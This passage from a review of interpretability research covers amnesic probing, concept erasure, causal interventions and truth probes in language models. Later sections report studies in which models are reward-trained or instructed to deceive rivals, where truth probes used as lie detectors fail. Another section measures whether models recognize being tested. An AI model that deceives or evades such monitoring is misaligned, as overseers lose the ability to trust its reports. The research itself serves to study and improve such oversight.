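| Part of speech, 12 classes | 31.8% | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 86.1% | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3% | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 58.5% | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes detected the start and end of phrases far better than chance, but removing this information did no damage to the output. Probes were least accurate on grammatical relations, yet removing those did the most damage. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance to the output was close to zero (about 0.09 in size, where 1 is perfect). Six properties are too few to rule out a relationship, since even a correlation of 0.8 would not be statistically significant. The phrase boundary result is stronger evidence, because one clear case is enough to show that a probe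 can detect a property that is irrelevant to the output.

The errors were also the kind expected from losing part-of-speech information. In a version where BERT could not see the target word, removing information about the 12 parts of speech cut accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, but accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. BERT began to predict content words where function words belonged, for example "rotate" for "and". Across 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, noun and verb predictions rose from 200 to 3,982.

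A null result applies only to the layer that the researchers edited. When Elazar and colleagues removed phrase boundaries from the middle layers instead, with the target word hidden, predictions got somewhat worse, so BERT may have finished using this information before the last layer. Removal can also be incomplete. When they removed part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, with the target word visible, probes on later layers recovered it with accuracy only 6 to 13 points below normal. The method removes only what a linear classifier can detect, and later layers can rebuild the property from what is left.

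### When removal takes correlated information too

Removing one property may also remove others that correlate with it, and the damage may come from losing those. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) raise this objection to amnesic probing in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers that correlate in the data, one for profession and one for gender, and a classifier predicts profession from the profession number alone. Kumar and colleagues prove that a probe for gender can still give some weight to the profession number, even if the gender number predicts gender perfectly, because doing so widens the margin between the two groups.

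Say the gender probe learns w = (1, 2). Two people have hidden states (1, 3) and (1, −3), where the first number represents profession and the second represents gender. Projecting out w turns these states into (−0.4, 0.2) and (2, −1). The profession classifier checks only whether the first number is positive, so it now assigns the two people different professions. Removing the probe's direction changed the classifier's answer for the first person even though the classifier never used gender.

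Kumar and colleagues found the same thing in experiments. They trained classifiers on data in which a concept never varied, so the classifiers could not have learned to use it, and then removed the concept with the method from amnesic probing. One classifier judged whether a sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words. Its accuracy fell to chance at every nonzero correlation between concept and label that they tested, but not when the two were uncorrelated. The accuracy of two tweet classifiers fell below 60% when the researchers removed the author's gender or race. Amnesic probing would have led to the wrong conclusion that all three classifiers used the removed concept. Comparing the results with the removal of random directions does little to prevent this error, because a random direction is unlikely to align with the information the task needs, so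 removing it does less damage.

Later methods try to remove less. *LEACE* (2023) proves that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess, under any convex loss (the usual kind in training), exactly when every class has the same average hidden state. This is because a linear classifier's expected loss can't be lower than its loss on the class averages, and if the averages are equal, it gives the same output for all of them. Making them equal requires removing at most one fewer direction than there are classes. The paper's method does this with the smallest possible average change to the hidden states. For 18 parts of speech in BERT, it removed 17 dimensions, while the older method removed 360.

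Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran three of the BERT experiments using LEACE and mean projection, a simpler method that projects out the differences between class averages. The table gives word accuracy after removing the property, then after removing the same number of random directions. Accuracy without any edit was 94.1%.

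| Property | Original method | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% / 4.7% | 79.5% / 94.0% | 86.8% / 93.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 14.6% / 4.9% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 71.0% / 94.0% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 73.0% / 90.2% | 86.9% / 94.1% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

With the original method, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so by the test's own rule there was no evidence that BERT used them. The newer methods do provide evidence, but the effect is smaller, with the removal of grammatical relations causing a drop of 7 to 15 points instead of 85. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues could not obtain the data to retest phrase boundaries. The original finding that removing them did no damage is less vulnerable, because a method that removes too much would exaggerate any damage.

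The results for parts of speech also extend to larger models. *LEACE* reports that LLaMA 7B's average prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text when the researchers erased information about parts of speech at every layer, and stayed at 0.69 when they erased random directions. A less precise method raised the error to 3.24, so a study that used only that method would have greatly overestimated the effect.

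Gentler methods spare unrelated information, but they can't leave correlated information untouched. If profession predicts gender, a linear classifier can guess gender from the number that represents profession, so any complete erasure has to change that number. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, come closest to solving this problem. Their method also removes all covariance between the hidden states and the concept, but it exactly preserves the hidden states' covariance with a chosen task label, such as profession. They prove that preserving this covariance makes no difference to the predictions if the final layer is then retrained without regularization. It does matter when the model stays frozen, as it must in a test of what the model uses. However, the researcher has to choose which information to protect, and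 a general language model has no single task label. If the choice of label changes the result, the experiment doesn't establish whether the model uses the concept.

Erasing a concept by making the averages of its positive and negative cases equal can also leave information about it behind. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still be informative by AUC, the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. Suppose nine of ten negative cases score −1 and one scores 9, while nine of ten positive cases score 1 and one scores −9. Both averages are 0, but the AUC is 0.81. So if erasing a concept this way has no effect on the output, the model may still be using the information that remains.

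### Swapping in a value and predicting the output

An interchange intervention combines activation patching with a hypothesis about what the patched state holds. This gives an exact prediction, whereas removal experiments give only the vague prediction that the model should get worse. In the three-number sum from Geiger and colleagues, the hypothesis was that one hidden state holds the sum of the first two numbers. The table shows what this hypothesis and two rivals predict when the network runs on 1, 2 and 3 with that state copied from a run on other numbers.

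| What the state might hold | State taken from 4, 5, 6 | State taken from 10, 20, 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the first two numbers | 9 + 3 = 12 | 30 + 3 = 33 |
| Sum of the last two numbers | 1 + 11 = 12 | 1 + 60 = 61 |
| The first number only | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 | 10 + 2 + 3 = 15 |

Without a swap, all three hypotheses predict the same correct answers, so ordinary outputs can't distinguish them. A single swap may not distinguish them either, because two of the hypotheses predict 12 for the numbers 4, 5 and 6. Researchers therefore test many pairs of inputs.

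Causal abstraction generalizes this test. The researcher writes a small program that might describe the network, here "s = a + b, then output s + c", and matches its variable s to a hidden state. The researcher then makes the same swap in the program and in the network. If the two outputs agree for every pair of inputs, the program is a causal abstraction of the network. If they agree for only some pairs, researchers report the share that agree, called interchange intervention accuracy. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) uses such statements about interventions to define what it means for a network to have a causal structure, and trains networks to satisfy them. *CAuSE* (2025) describes the training objective, which penalizes any difference between two networks' output probabilities after the same swap.

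A network may spread one variable over several numbers. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) handles this with distributed interchange interventions, which translate the hidden state into new coordinates, swap values there and translate back. The earlier network with hidden state (x₁, 3x₁ + x₂) and output weights (−2, 1) shows why this is necessary. On the inputs 1 and 2 its hidden state is (1, 5), and on 10 and 20 it is (10, 50). A researcher who thinks the second number holds x₂ would swap in 50 and expect 1 + 20 = 21, but the output is −2 + 50 = 48. A distributed intervention instead recovers (x₁, x₂) = (1, 2) from the hidden state, changes it to (1, 20) and translates it back to (1, 23), which gives the expected output of −2 + 23 = 21. The network does use x₂, and the simpler swap failed only because the second number holds 3x₁ + x₂ rather than x₂ alone.

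A prediction of the exact output is much less likely to come true by accident than a prediction that the output will get worse. Correlated information is also less of a problem, because if the state held something that only correlated with a + b, some swaps would break the correlation and give the wrong sum. But the test requires a hypothesis precise enough to write as a program, which is easy for addition and much harder for honesty. Any edit can also succeed or fail for misleading reasons.

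### Matching the claim to the evidence

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) organizes these arguments by the three kinds of causal question that the computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguished. Its main example is a model that refuses harmful requests, and the counterfactual question concerns a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around such refusals.

| Kind of claim | Question | Evidence it needs | What that evidence leaves open |
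|---|---|---|---|
| Associational | Do hidden states predict whether the model refuses? | A probe on prompts labelled by the model's response | Whether this layer computes refusal |
| Interventional | Does editing the hidden state change how often the model refuses? | Edits across a set of prompts | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether it works on new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | On one prompt where a jailbreak worked, what edit would have made the model refuse? | The outcome for that same prompt under the edit, with a model of what else stays fixed | Whether the same edit works on other prompts |

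Evidence for one kind of claim does not support the kinds below it in the table. A probe might predict refusal only because an earlier layer encodes something else, such as the topic of the request, that affects both the hidden state and the refusal. Intervening on the state would test whether the state itself affects refusal. But a successful intervention shows only that the edit is sufficient to change refusals on average, not that the state is necessary for refusal, because another pathway might also produce it.

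Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, which may be too pessimistic for some claims about models. A researcher with the model's weights can rerun the same prompt with a different hidden state and compare the outputs, whereas a doctor can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. It is harder to find an edit that changes only "refusal", which is again the problem of correlated information.

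In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence. That count depends on how they interpreted common verbs. For example, a researcher who writes that a layer "encodes" refusal may mean only that a probe can decode refusal from that layer. Joshi and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the field's unsettled vocabulary, not to unreliable findings. In many cases, then, researchers can correct the mismatch by using a more modest verb, and they need another experiment only if they mean the stronger claim.

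## The case for starting from behaviour

In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017), Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues argue that neuroscientists have to study a behaviour directly, working out what problem the animal is solving and by what steps, before they can work out what a circuit contributes to it. They object to sentences like "circuit X is involved in behaviour Y", which often follow an experiment that manipulated a circuit. Such a sentence only repeats the result, that changing the circuit changed the behaviour, and using "encodes", "mediates" or "underlies" instead adds nothing more.

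Applied to language models, the argument implies that a finding about hidden states gets its meaning from what the model does across many situations. On this view, even a successful edit to those states is not enough, because it identifies a cause of the behaviour without explaining how the model produces it.

### The argument from neuroscience

Krakauer and colleagues borrow an analogy from the neuroscientist David Marr, who compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying flight through feathers alone. Someone who had only an ostrich feather would be unlikely to guess that flight exists, but watching birds flap their wings shows what to look for in a feather.

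A close parallel to probing comes from research on mirror neurons. These cells in a monkey's premotor cortex fire both when the monkey pursues a goal and when it watches another individual do the same. Researchers could decode the same intention in both cases and concluded that the monkey understands what the other individual intends. But the experiments included no independent behavioural test of understanding, so this conclusion was an interpretation rather than a result. It is easy to make the same inference with truth probes, going from "truth is decodable" to "the model knows".

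Research on electric fish shows how studying behaviour can correct a study of the brain. The fish generate an electric field and sense objects in the dark by detecting distortions in it. Researchers used to study the fish's brain by distorting the field across the whole body, but fish treat those distortions as communication, and prey distort the field only locally. Researchers fully understood this only after they had tracked fish hunting in three dimensions and computed the signals that reached the brain. When they then applied local distortions, they found a filtering system in the hindbrain that handled them differently from whole-body distortions.

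Complete access to the inside of a system is not enough either. Krakauer and colleagues describe how Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor running three classic video games. They disabled transistors, recorded the activity of transistors and searched the recordings for patterns. Engineers already know that the chip fetches, decodes and executes instructions, but none of the methods came close to recovering this. Krakauer and colleagues suggest that an engineer who began with what the games require of the chip would have made more progress, but neither they nor Jonas and Kording tested this.

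They want researchers to use both behavioural studies for understanding and interventions for testing causes, and they think the behavioural studies should usually come first.

### Belief or acceptance

*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) applies this argument to the search for beliefs, desires and intentions in language models. Researchers who look for a belief usually list what beliefs do, find an internal state that does those things, and conclude that it is a belief. Friedman and Duede object that different mental states can match the same list, and that only observation across contexts can tell them apart.

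Their test case is the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing a claim and accepting it. Accepting a claim means treating it as settled when deciding how to act, whether or not one believes it. A defence lawyer may accept that her client is innocent, and plan the whole case around it, without believing it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same from one context to the next, while acceptances vary with the practical stakes. A lawyer who only accepts her client's innocence may therefore drop the assumption at home and keep it in court, even after a credible witness contradicts it. If she believed it, she would still believe it at home, and the witness would give her doubts.

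The training data for a truth probe are normally labelled statements that the model processes in one plain setting, without varying the evidence or the stakes. In that setting, a state that stores what the model believes and a state that stores what it accepts could both separate true statements from false ones.

The four conditions for a belief-like representation from Herrmann and Levinstein do not settle the matter, and only one of them requires outputs:

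| Condition | How to test it | Does the test need the model's outputs? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Compare the probe's verdicts with known facts | No |
| Coherence | Compare its verdicts on rewordings, negations and combinations of sentences | No |
| Uniformity | Apply the same probe to different subjects | No |
| Use | Check whether the state guides what the model produces | Yes |

Outputs are also indirectly relevant to accuracy. Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy because true beliefs should help explain why a model performs well. There would be little point in calling a state a belief if it were often wrong and its errors didn't affect performance.

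The three conditions that can be checked without outputs leave many candidates besides belief. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that on any usable set of settled facts, "true" coincides with "true and easy to verify online". Coherence can be tested without settled facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should still sum to one. But properties such as "believed by most Westerners" can also be coherent enough to pass. Adding the condition of use doesn't exclude acceptance, since people act on what they accept. Friedman and Duede argue that acceptances can also hold across subjects and have to be somewhat coherent, which means that many internal states would qualify as both belief and acceptance.

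This is a good objection to probes tested in only one setting, but it does not rule out hidden states as evidence. A researcher could run the same probe while varying the evidence in the prompt and the stakes separately, and see which affects its score. Friedman and Duede regard designing a suitable dataset as a research task in itself.

Outputs have a similar weakness, because stakes affect actions even when beliefs stay the same. Suppose an agent is 95% confident that a mushroom is edible. It gains 1 from eating an edible mushroom and loses L from eating a poisonous one. It should eat if 0.95 × 1 > 0.05 × L, or L < 19. If L rises to 100, it should refuse, although its confidence has not changed. An observer who saw only the refusal might conclude that the agent had merely accepted that the mushroom was edible. A reliable internal measure of confidence would have stayed at 95%.

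A single answer also doesn't reveal how much evidence it is based on. Someone who has seen 7 successes in 10 trials and someone who has seen 70 in 100 may both estimate the success rate at 70%. After five more trials, all failures, the first estimate drops to 47% and the second only to 67%. In November 2026, *Same Answer, Different Future* tested this kind of difference in nine open-weight models. A model can arrive at the same prediction by observing outcomes, reading a summary of them, being told a rate, or being steered. How firmly the models held a prediction against new evidence depended less on the amount of earlier evidence than on its form and on the question used to elicit the prediction. The largest models were no closer to what the evidence warranted than the smallest. To find out what a model believes, a researcher therefore has to follow its answers as new evidence comes in.

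### Readings that change during a conversation

If the meaning of an internal finding depends on context, some measurements that work in one setting should fail in another. In January, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, reported a clear case. They gave Gemma 3 27B a set of yes-or-no questions, each once with "Yes" and once with "No" already filled in as its answer, and recorded the hidden state at the answer token. A linear probe learned to separate true answers from false ones. They summarized its performance on a set of questions by a margin:

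margin = Σ (probe score of the true answer − probe score of the false answer)

If the true answer scores 3 and the false one −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. A negative margin means the probe scores the false answers as more factual overall.

The researchers' first probe failed when they told the model in the prompt that it was "opposite day" and gave it a few reversed answers. The margin for basic science questions turned negative, which suggests that the probe had learned which answer the model was supposed to give rather than which was true. They therefore added opposite-day prompts to the training data so that the probe had to find a direction that marks true answers even when the model gives false ones.

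They then replayed two conversations to Gemma as if it had taken part in them. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness, and in the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The improved probe's margin stayed positive for general questions but became negative for questions about each conversation's topic.

The model's answers changed along with the margins. The table gives the share that were correct:

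| Questions about | No earlier conversation | Opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| AI consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

This could mean that the direction stopped representing factuality, or that it still marks what the model treats as true in its current role, even when that is false. The answers fit the second reading, since on these topics the model also made the false claims that the probe rated as factual. Because the hidden states and the answers agreed, someone using the probe as a lie detector would have had to check the answers against the facts to find the error.

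Further tests suggest that the change depends on the model's role rather than on evidence. In a scripted debate where the model argued alternately for and against its being conscious, the margin shifted back and forth depending on which side the model was arguing. Science fiction stories on similar themes had much less effect. After the chakras conversation, a single exchange in which the model criticized its earlier replies partly restored the margin. Lampinen and colleagues see this as role play rather than a change of belief. It resembles what Bratman calls acceptance, and detecting it required testing the model in different contexts.

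If a model stored truth along one dimension but reversed the direction for some subjects, Herrmann and Levinstein would say it encoded truth differently for those subjects, which violates their uniformity condition. By the same reasoning, a direction that reverses during a conversation violates the condition too, and testing a probe only on isolated questions would never reveal the reversal.

The study used only a few conversations. The effect was weaker in the 12B version of Gemma and nearly absent in the 4B version. Qwen3 14B answered the consciousness questions at chance even without a conversation, so the researchers could repeat only the opposite-day test on it. Because the probe examined the hidden state after the answer was in place, the experiment cannot show that this state produced the model's answers.

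### Readings that depend on the researcher's wording

A measurement can also change even though the model stays the same. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, August 2026) examines a common way to measure whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. Researchers take the model's average hidden state on prompts that announce a test, subtract its average on prompts that describe ordinary use, and use the resulting direction to score a separate set of labelled prompts. The model's result is the AUC's largest distance from 0.5 at any layer. Some researchers have compared these results across models to find out whether larger models are more aware of tests.

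The method does not specify how to word the announcement. Noël wrote six descriptions of a test and six of ordinary use, combined them into 36 pairs, and put the same task text inside each. The table shows results for four sizes of Qwen2.5, in billions of parameters. All rows use the same description of the test but different descriptions of ordinary use.

| Ordinary use described as | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log of model size |
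|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent midway through a task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A service answering requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher using the first wording would report that awareness of tests grows with model size, while one using the third would report that it shrinks. Across all 36 pairs, the correlations ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, with 21 positive and 15 negative. Two earlier studies reported opposite trends, and both results fall within this range.

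Four models are very few for a correlation, but the differences between wordings are not just noise. When Noël split the scoring prompts in half, each wording showed a similar trend in both halves, with an estimated reliability of 0.874 out of 1. Correlations of both signs also appeared in two other model families. The choice of task texts barely affected the directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995 between directions from separate halves of the texts. Directions from different wordings had a similarity of only 0.37. Differences between models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the scores.

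Noël reports no model outputs, but the outputs on the 400 scoring prompts could not have differed between wordings, because the models and those prompts stayed the same and only the direction changed. The movement here therefore reflects nothing about the models' behaviour, whereas in the chakras conversation Gemma's answers moved with the margin.

Another problem was that the "test" scoring prompts were multiple-choice questions and the others were real user requests, so a classifier that only counted words could separate them with an AUC of 0.993. Directions that Noël built with randomly swapped labels reached 70% to 116% of the scores in one of the earlier studies. These results show that scores from a single wording are a poor basis for comparing models. They don't show that models fail to represent being tested, and Noël doesn't claim that they do.

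### A truth probe that scored below chance

Some probes for truth score far below chance on models that have learned to deceive. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, showed that the choice of training data can produce the same result, so such a score does not by itself show that a model has hidden the truth or no longer represents it.

Jayabahu's experiment is a game in which the prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report it truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. It answers with a letter, using a code that changes on every trial, so the letter alone does not reveal the bit.

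Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies. In those conversations the true bit and the answer the game calls for are always the same, so training the probe to predict one or the other gives exactly the same probe. With rivals, the two are always opposites. Swapping the labels reverses every comparison behind the AUC, so an AUC of a becomes 1 − a. Therefore, on rival trials,

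AUC for the required answer = 1 − AUC for the truth

A probe that scores 0.006 as a detector of truth scores 0.994 as a detector of the required answer. The score is far from chance, so the probe detects something closely related to the bit, but we can't tell from its training data whether that is truth or the required answer.

The table shows what several models answered and how well two kinds of probe, using hidden states from the final layer, ranked the true bit on rival trials. Reward training reinforced telling allies the truth and deceiving rivals.

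| Model | False answers to rivals | AUC, trained on allies only | AUC, trained on allies and rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, reward-trained | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed to deceive rivals | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained with other settings | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |

The outputs in the first row are enough to show that Gemma still had the bit. Without it, the model would have been wrong about half the time. Gemma gave rivals a false answer every time and told allies the truth, which required using both the bit and the identity of the person asking. The model in the last row gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, so about half of those answers were false by coincidence. A researcher has to count the false answers separately for each value of the bit to notice this.

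A second experiment changed the probe's score while the outputs stayed almost the same. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B different instructions to deceive rivals and trained a new probe on the ally trials for each instruction. Under two of the instructions, the model lied to rivals at nearly the same rate, 80.3% and 80.5%, but the probes scored 0.998 and 0.080. Both probes had been perfect on held-out ally trials, so the usual check would not have shown which would fail. A probe trained on another instruction and left unchanged scored 0.986 under the second instruction.

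The prompt stated the bit, so the successful probes may have detected a retained copy of it rather than something the model worked out. Jayabahu therefore tested a version in which the model had to infer the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. A probe trained on both allies and rivals still reached 1.000, but only in later layers. The models in this version deceived rivals only part of the time, so the test did not reproduce the case of a model that always lies.

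### Objections to putting behaviour first

Herrmann and Levinstein defend looking inside models on the grounds that researchers can record every hidden state and weight, edit them precisely, and restart the model from the same state as often as they like. Friedman and Duede quote a similar reply from Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein, who describe this access as "perfect". Herrmann and Levinstein also argued in 2024 that models offer little behaviour to study, because they don't plan far ahead and can't be paid for honest forecasts. That argument is much weaker now that models can search the web, run code and send email.

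Access to every hidden state lets researchers learn more from each run, but it doesn't widen the range of situations they examine. A complete record of Gemma's hidden states at the start of the chakras conversation would not have included the later reversal. Researchers who rely on hidden states therefore have to sample contexts just as widely as those who rely on behaviour.

A second objection is that behaviour changes with context too. Friedman and Duede describe a study by Geng and colleagues (2025) that asked models for their views and observed related choices, such as whether a model picked disposable or reusable utensils. After the models debated the issue or read about it, both their stated views and their choices shifted. Friedman and Duede present this as a useful result that needed no access to hidden states. The shift also means that behaviour early in a conversation is a poor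 guide to behaviour later. Friedman and Duede accept that conclusions from one context may not hold in another, and that caution makes progress slow.

Even choosing which behaviour to study is difficult. Krakauer and colleagues recommend behaviours that matter in an animal's natural life. Froemke (2026), in *But What Behavior?*, replies that species such as humans and mice adapt to so many environments that they may have no natural habitat. Behavioural tests can also give conflicting results. Voles without a receptor for the hormone oxytocin preferred their partner after five days together, but not after six hours. Froemke adds that artificial conditions can be especially informative. For example, people who wore moulds in their ears for six weeks gradually relearned how to judge how high up a sound came from, and lost no accuracy when they took the moulds out. The brain can evidently store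 more than one map of where sounds come from.

Language models are also generalists. Friedman and Duede treat conversation as the models' natural environment, and propose varying their training, standing instructions, type of prompt, available tools and how much conversation came before. Froemke's objection weakens the case for favouring natural settings, but not the case for testing in many different settings.

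Behavioural tests also can't easily show that a model lacks an ability. Friedman and Duede ask for severe tests, which a model would almost certainly fail if it lacked the ability being tested. They would also like a failure to show that the ability is missing, at least in that context. This second requirement is much harder to meet, as Gemma's failure to write "Volvo Buses" shows.

Some researchers would start from internal mechanisms instead. Poeppel and Adolfi (2020), in *Against the Epistemological Primacy of the Hardware*, criticize the neuroscientist György Buzsáki for proposing that psychological concepts should come out of the study of the brain instead of guiding it. Research on a model that plays the board game Othello gives Buzsáki's view some support. Probes for the state of the board give very different results depending on whether researchers label the pieces by colour or by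 whether they belong to the player about to move. Both labellings describe the same positions and allow the same moves, so researchers could not tell from the model's moves which one fits its hidden states.

Finally, better-designed probes avoided some of the failures. Adding rival trials to the training data raised the AUC in Jayabahu's game from 0.006 to 1.000, although it also doubled the number of examples, so the variety of the data may not account for the whole gain. Noël estimates that comparing models reliably would take about nine wordings if the models differ as much as published scores suggest. Adding more test prompts would barely help. But adding opposite-day prompts to the training data did not stop the probe of Lampinen and colleagues from failing on the chakras conversation, because training on one kind of misleading context did not carry over to another. Jayabahu's remedy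 also requires examples of deception with the truth labelled, and anyone monitoring a model that has never been caught lying may have none.

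## Whether probe scores predict how models behave

Probe scores would be much more useful if they predicted behaviour. A model in which a property is easier to decode would then usually handle that property better, so researchers could compare models by probing their hidden states. Most tests of this idea concern either social bias or grammar, where the right answers are largely settled.

### Parse trees and grammatical choices

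Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested the idea on 32 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. They measured behaviour with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The sentences in each pair differ in one detail that makes the second ungrammatical, and linguists call them a minimal pair:

- The prints of every vase aggravate Nina.
- The prints of every vase aggravates Nina.

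A model gets the pair right if it gives the first sentence a higher probability than the second. For a left-to-right model, a sentence's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The words before the verb are the same in both sentences, so the result depends on the probabilities of the verb and what follows it. To prefer "aggravate", the model has to match the verb to "prints" rather than the closer noun, "vase".

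A parse tree records which words depend on which. In the tree for this sentence, one edge joins "prints" to "aggravate" and another joins "vase" to "prints". Agarwal and colleagues call the first the critical edge because the form of the verb depends on it.

Their main probe, the structural probe, converts each word's hidden state into 256 numbers. Training adjusts the conversion so that the squared distance between two words matches the number of edges between them in the tree. "Prints" should end up at a squared distance of 1 from "aggravate" and "vase" at 2, even though "vase" is next to the verb in the sentence. Linking all the words with the smallest total distance gives a predicted tree, and the probe's score is the share of true edges that this tree contains. A second probe, the orthogonal structural probe, does the same with more numbers per word. A third, the head-word probe, predicts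 which word each word depends on. For each model, the researchers used the layer where the probe worked best on newspaper text, which was usually in the first half of the network.

Some models may have generally better hidden states, which could raise both their probe scores and their BLiMP scores even if syntax doesn't link the two. The researchers therefore added a control probe unrelated to sentence structure. It predicts how far apart two words are in GloVe, an older set of fixed word embeddings, using only pairs with the same part of speech.

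They then fitted a straight line for each probe:

BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × probe score

The table gives the slope β₁, its p-value, and the adjusted R², which is roughly the share of the variation between models that the line explains. The researchers trained the control probe on the layers they had chosen for the structural probe and again on those for the head-word probe.

| Probe | All of BLiMP: slope | p | Adjusted R² | Anaphor agreement: slope | p | Adjusted R² |
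|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 | 0.165 | 0.019 | 0.268 |
| Orthogonal structural | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 | 0.173 | 0.002 | 0.364 |
| Head-word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 | 0.102 | 1.0 | 0.005 |
| Control, structural probe's layers | 0.127 | 0.165 | 0.032 | 0.025 | 1.0 | 0.005 |
| Control, head-word probe's layers | 0.043 | 0.031 | 0.117 | 0.004 | 1.0 | −0.025 |

According to the first row, a model whose probe finds ten percentage points more of the edges should score about 1.3 points higher on BLiMP, but a slope of this size could easily arise by chance. The only probe that significantly predicted overall accuracy was a control, and its slope was tiny. The structural probe also didn't predict accuracy on subject–verb agreement (slope −0.108), even though agreement seems to depend directly on the parse tree.

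Anaphor agreement, which requires a word like "herself" to match the noun it refers to, was the only one of 13 kinds of grammar that any syntax probe predicted significantly. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that this is a coincidence, because the control probe, which has no connection to syntax, significantly predicted another of the 13, the use of irregular forms such as "broke" and "broken" (slope 0.287, p = 0.009). A single success for the syntax probes is therefore weak evidence. The correlation may still be real, because the control did not predict anaphor agreement, and adding it to the regression left the structural probe's slope almost unchanged, at 0.168 (p = 0.040).

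The researchers also checked individual sentences in four difficult sets. Two tested subject–verb agreement and two tested filler-gap dependencies, in which a word like "who" is the object of a later verb. In three of the four sets, for most models, the probe's result matched the model's only 40% to 60% of the time, meaning that the probe found the critical edge and the model got the pair right, or both failed. That is about what you would expect if the two were unrelated. For example, if a model gets half the pairs right, unrelated results match half the time, however often the probe finds the edge. A high match rate would not have been strong evidence of a link either, since two unrelated successes that each happen 90% of the time match in 82% of cases.

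### How much the null result rules out

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that probing does not predict performance on these tests at all, which goes further than their data allow. The structural probe's regression corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28 between probe score and accuracy. With 32 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.57, so a moderate relationship is still possible. The true uncertainty is larger because many of the models are related. For example, four are versions of GPT-2 and four are versions of Pythia. But even a correlation of 0.57 would explain only about a third of the variation in accuracy between models, so these probe scores could not replace the benchmark.

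The models' BLiMP scores were also close together, which left little variation to predict. Some of that variation may have nothing to do with syntax, since 11 of the 32 models don't read strictly from left to right and had to be scored differently. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of research on syntax in language models, also warns that BLiMP averages very different cases with equal weight, which can hide differences in difficulty. BLiMP's sentences come from templates, so 1,000 sentences that repeat a few structures may provide much less evidence than 1,000 varied ones.

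A more basic problem is that most of a parse tree is irrelevant to any one pair. The tree for the sentence about Nina has six edges, so a probe that finds all but the critical one scores 83%, while a probe that finds only the critical one scores 17%. An average over whole trees is therefore a poor measure of whether the probe finds the edge the model needs to choose the verb. The tests on critical edges avoid this problem and still showed little agreement, but they covered only four of the 67 sets.

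Even a correlation of exactly zero between probe scores and accuracy would not show that models ignore syntax. Suppose three models all rely on parse trees and each gets 85% of pairs right, but they encode the trees differently, so a linear probe recovers 60% of the edges in one model, 70% in the next and 80% in the last. The probe's score would not predict accuracy, even though every model uses parse trees. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that models may encode syntax nonlinearly, in which case any linear probe distorts it.

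Interventions provide direct evidence that models use syntax. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, used activation patching on pairs such as "The man knows who the teacher liked" and "The man knows that the teacher liked". The first sentence can end there, while the second needs an object such as "her". In Pythia 1B, the same few attention heads in the middle layers carried the information that decides between these continuations in seven filler-gap constructions. Strengthening their output improved the model's accuracy on acceptability benchmarks. The larger Pythia models, two of which Agarwal and colleagues also tested, had a similar shared mechanism. Yet across the 32 models, the structural probe's score had no relationship with accuracy on filler-gap dependencies (slope −0.028). A model can apparently track which verb "who"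 belongs to without having a complete parse tree that a probe could recover.

### Probing for grammaticality itself

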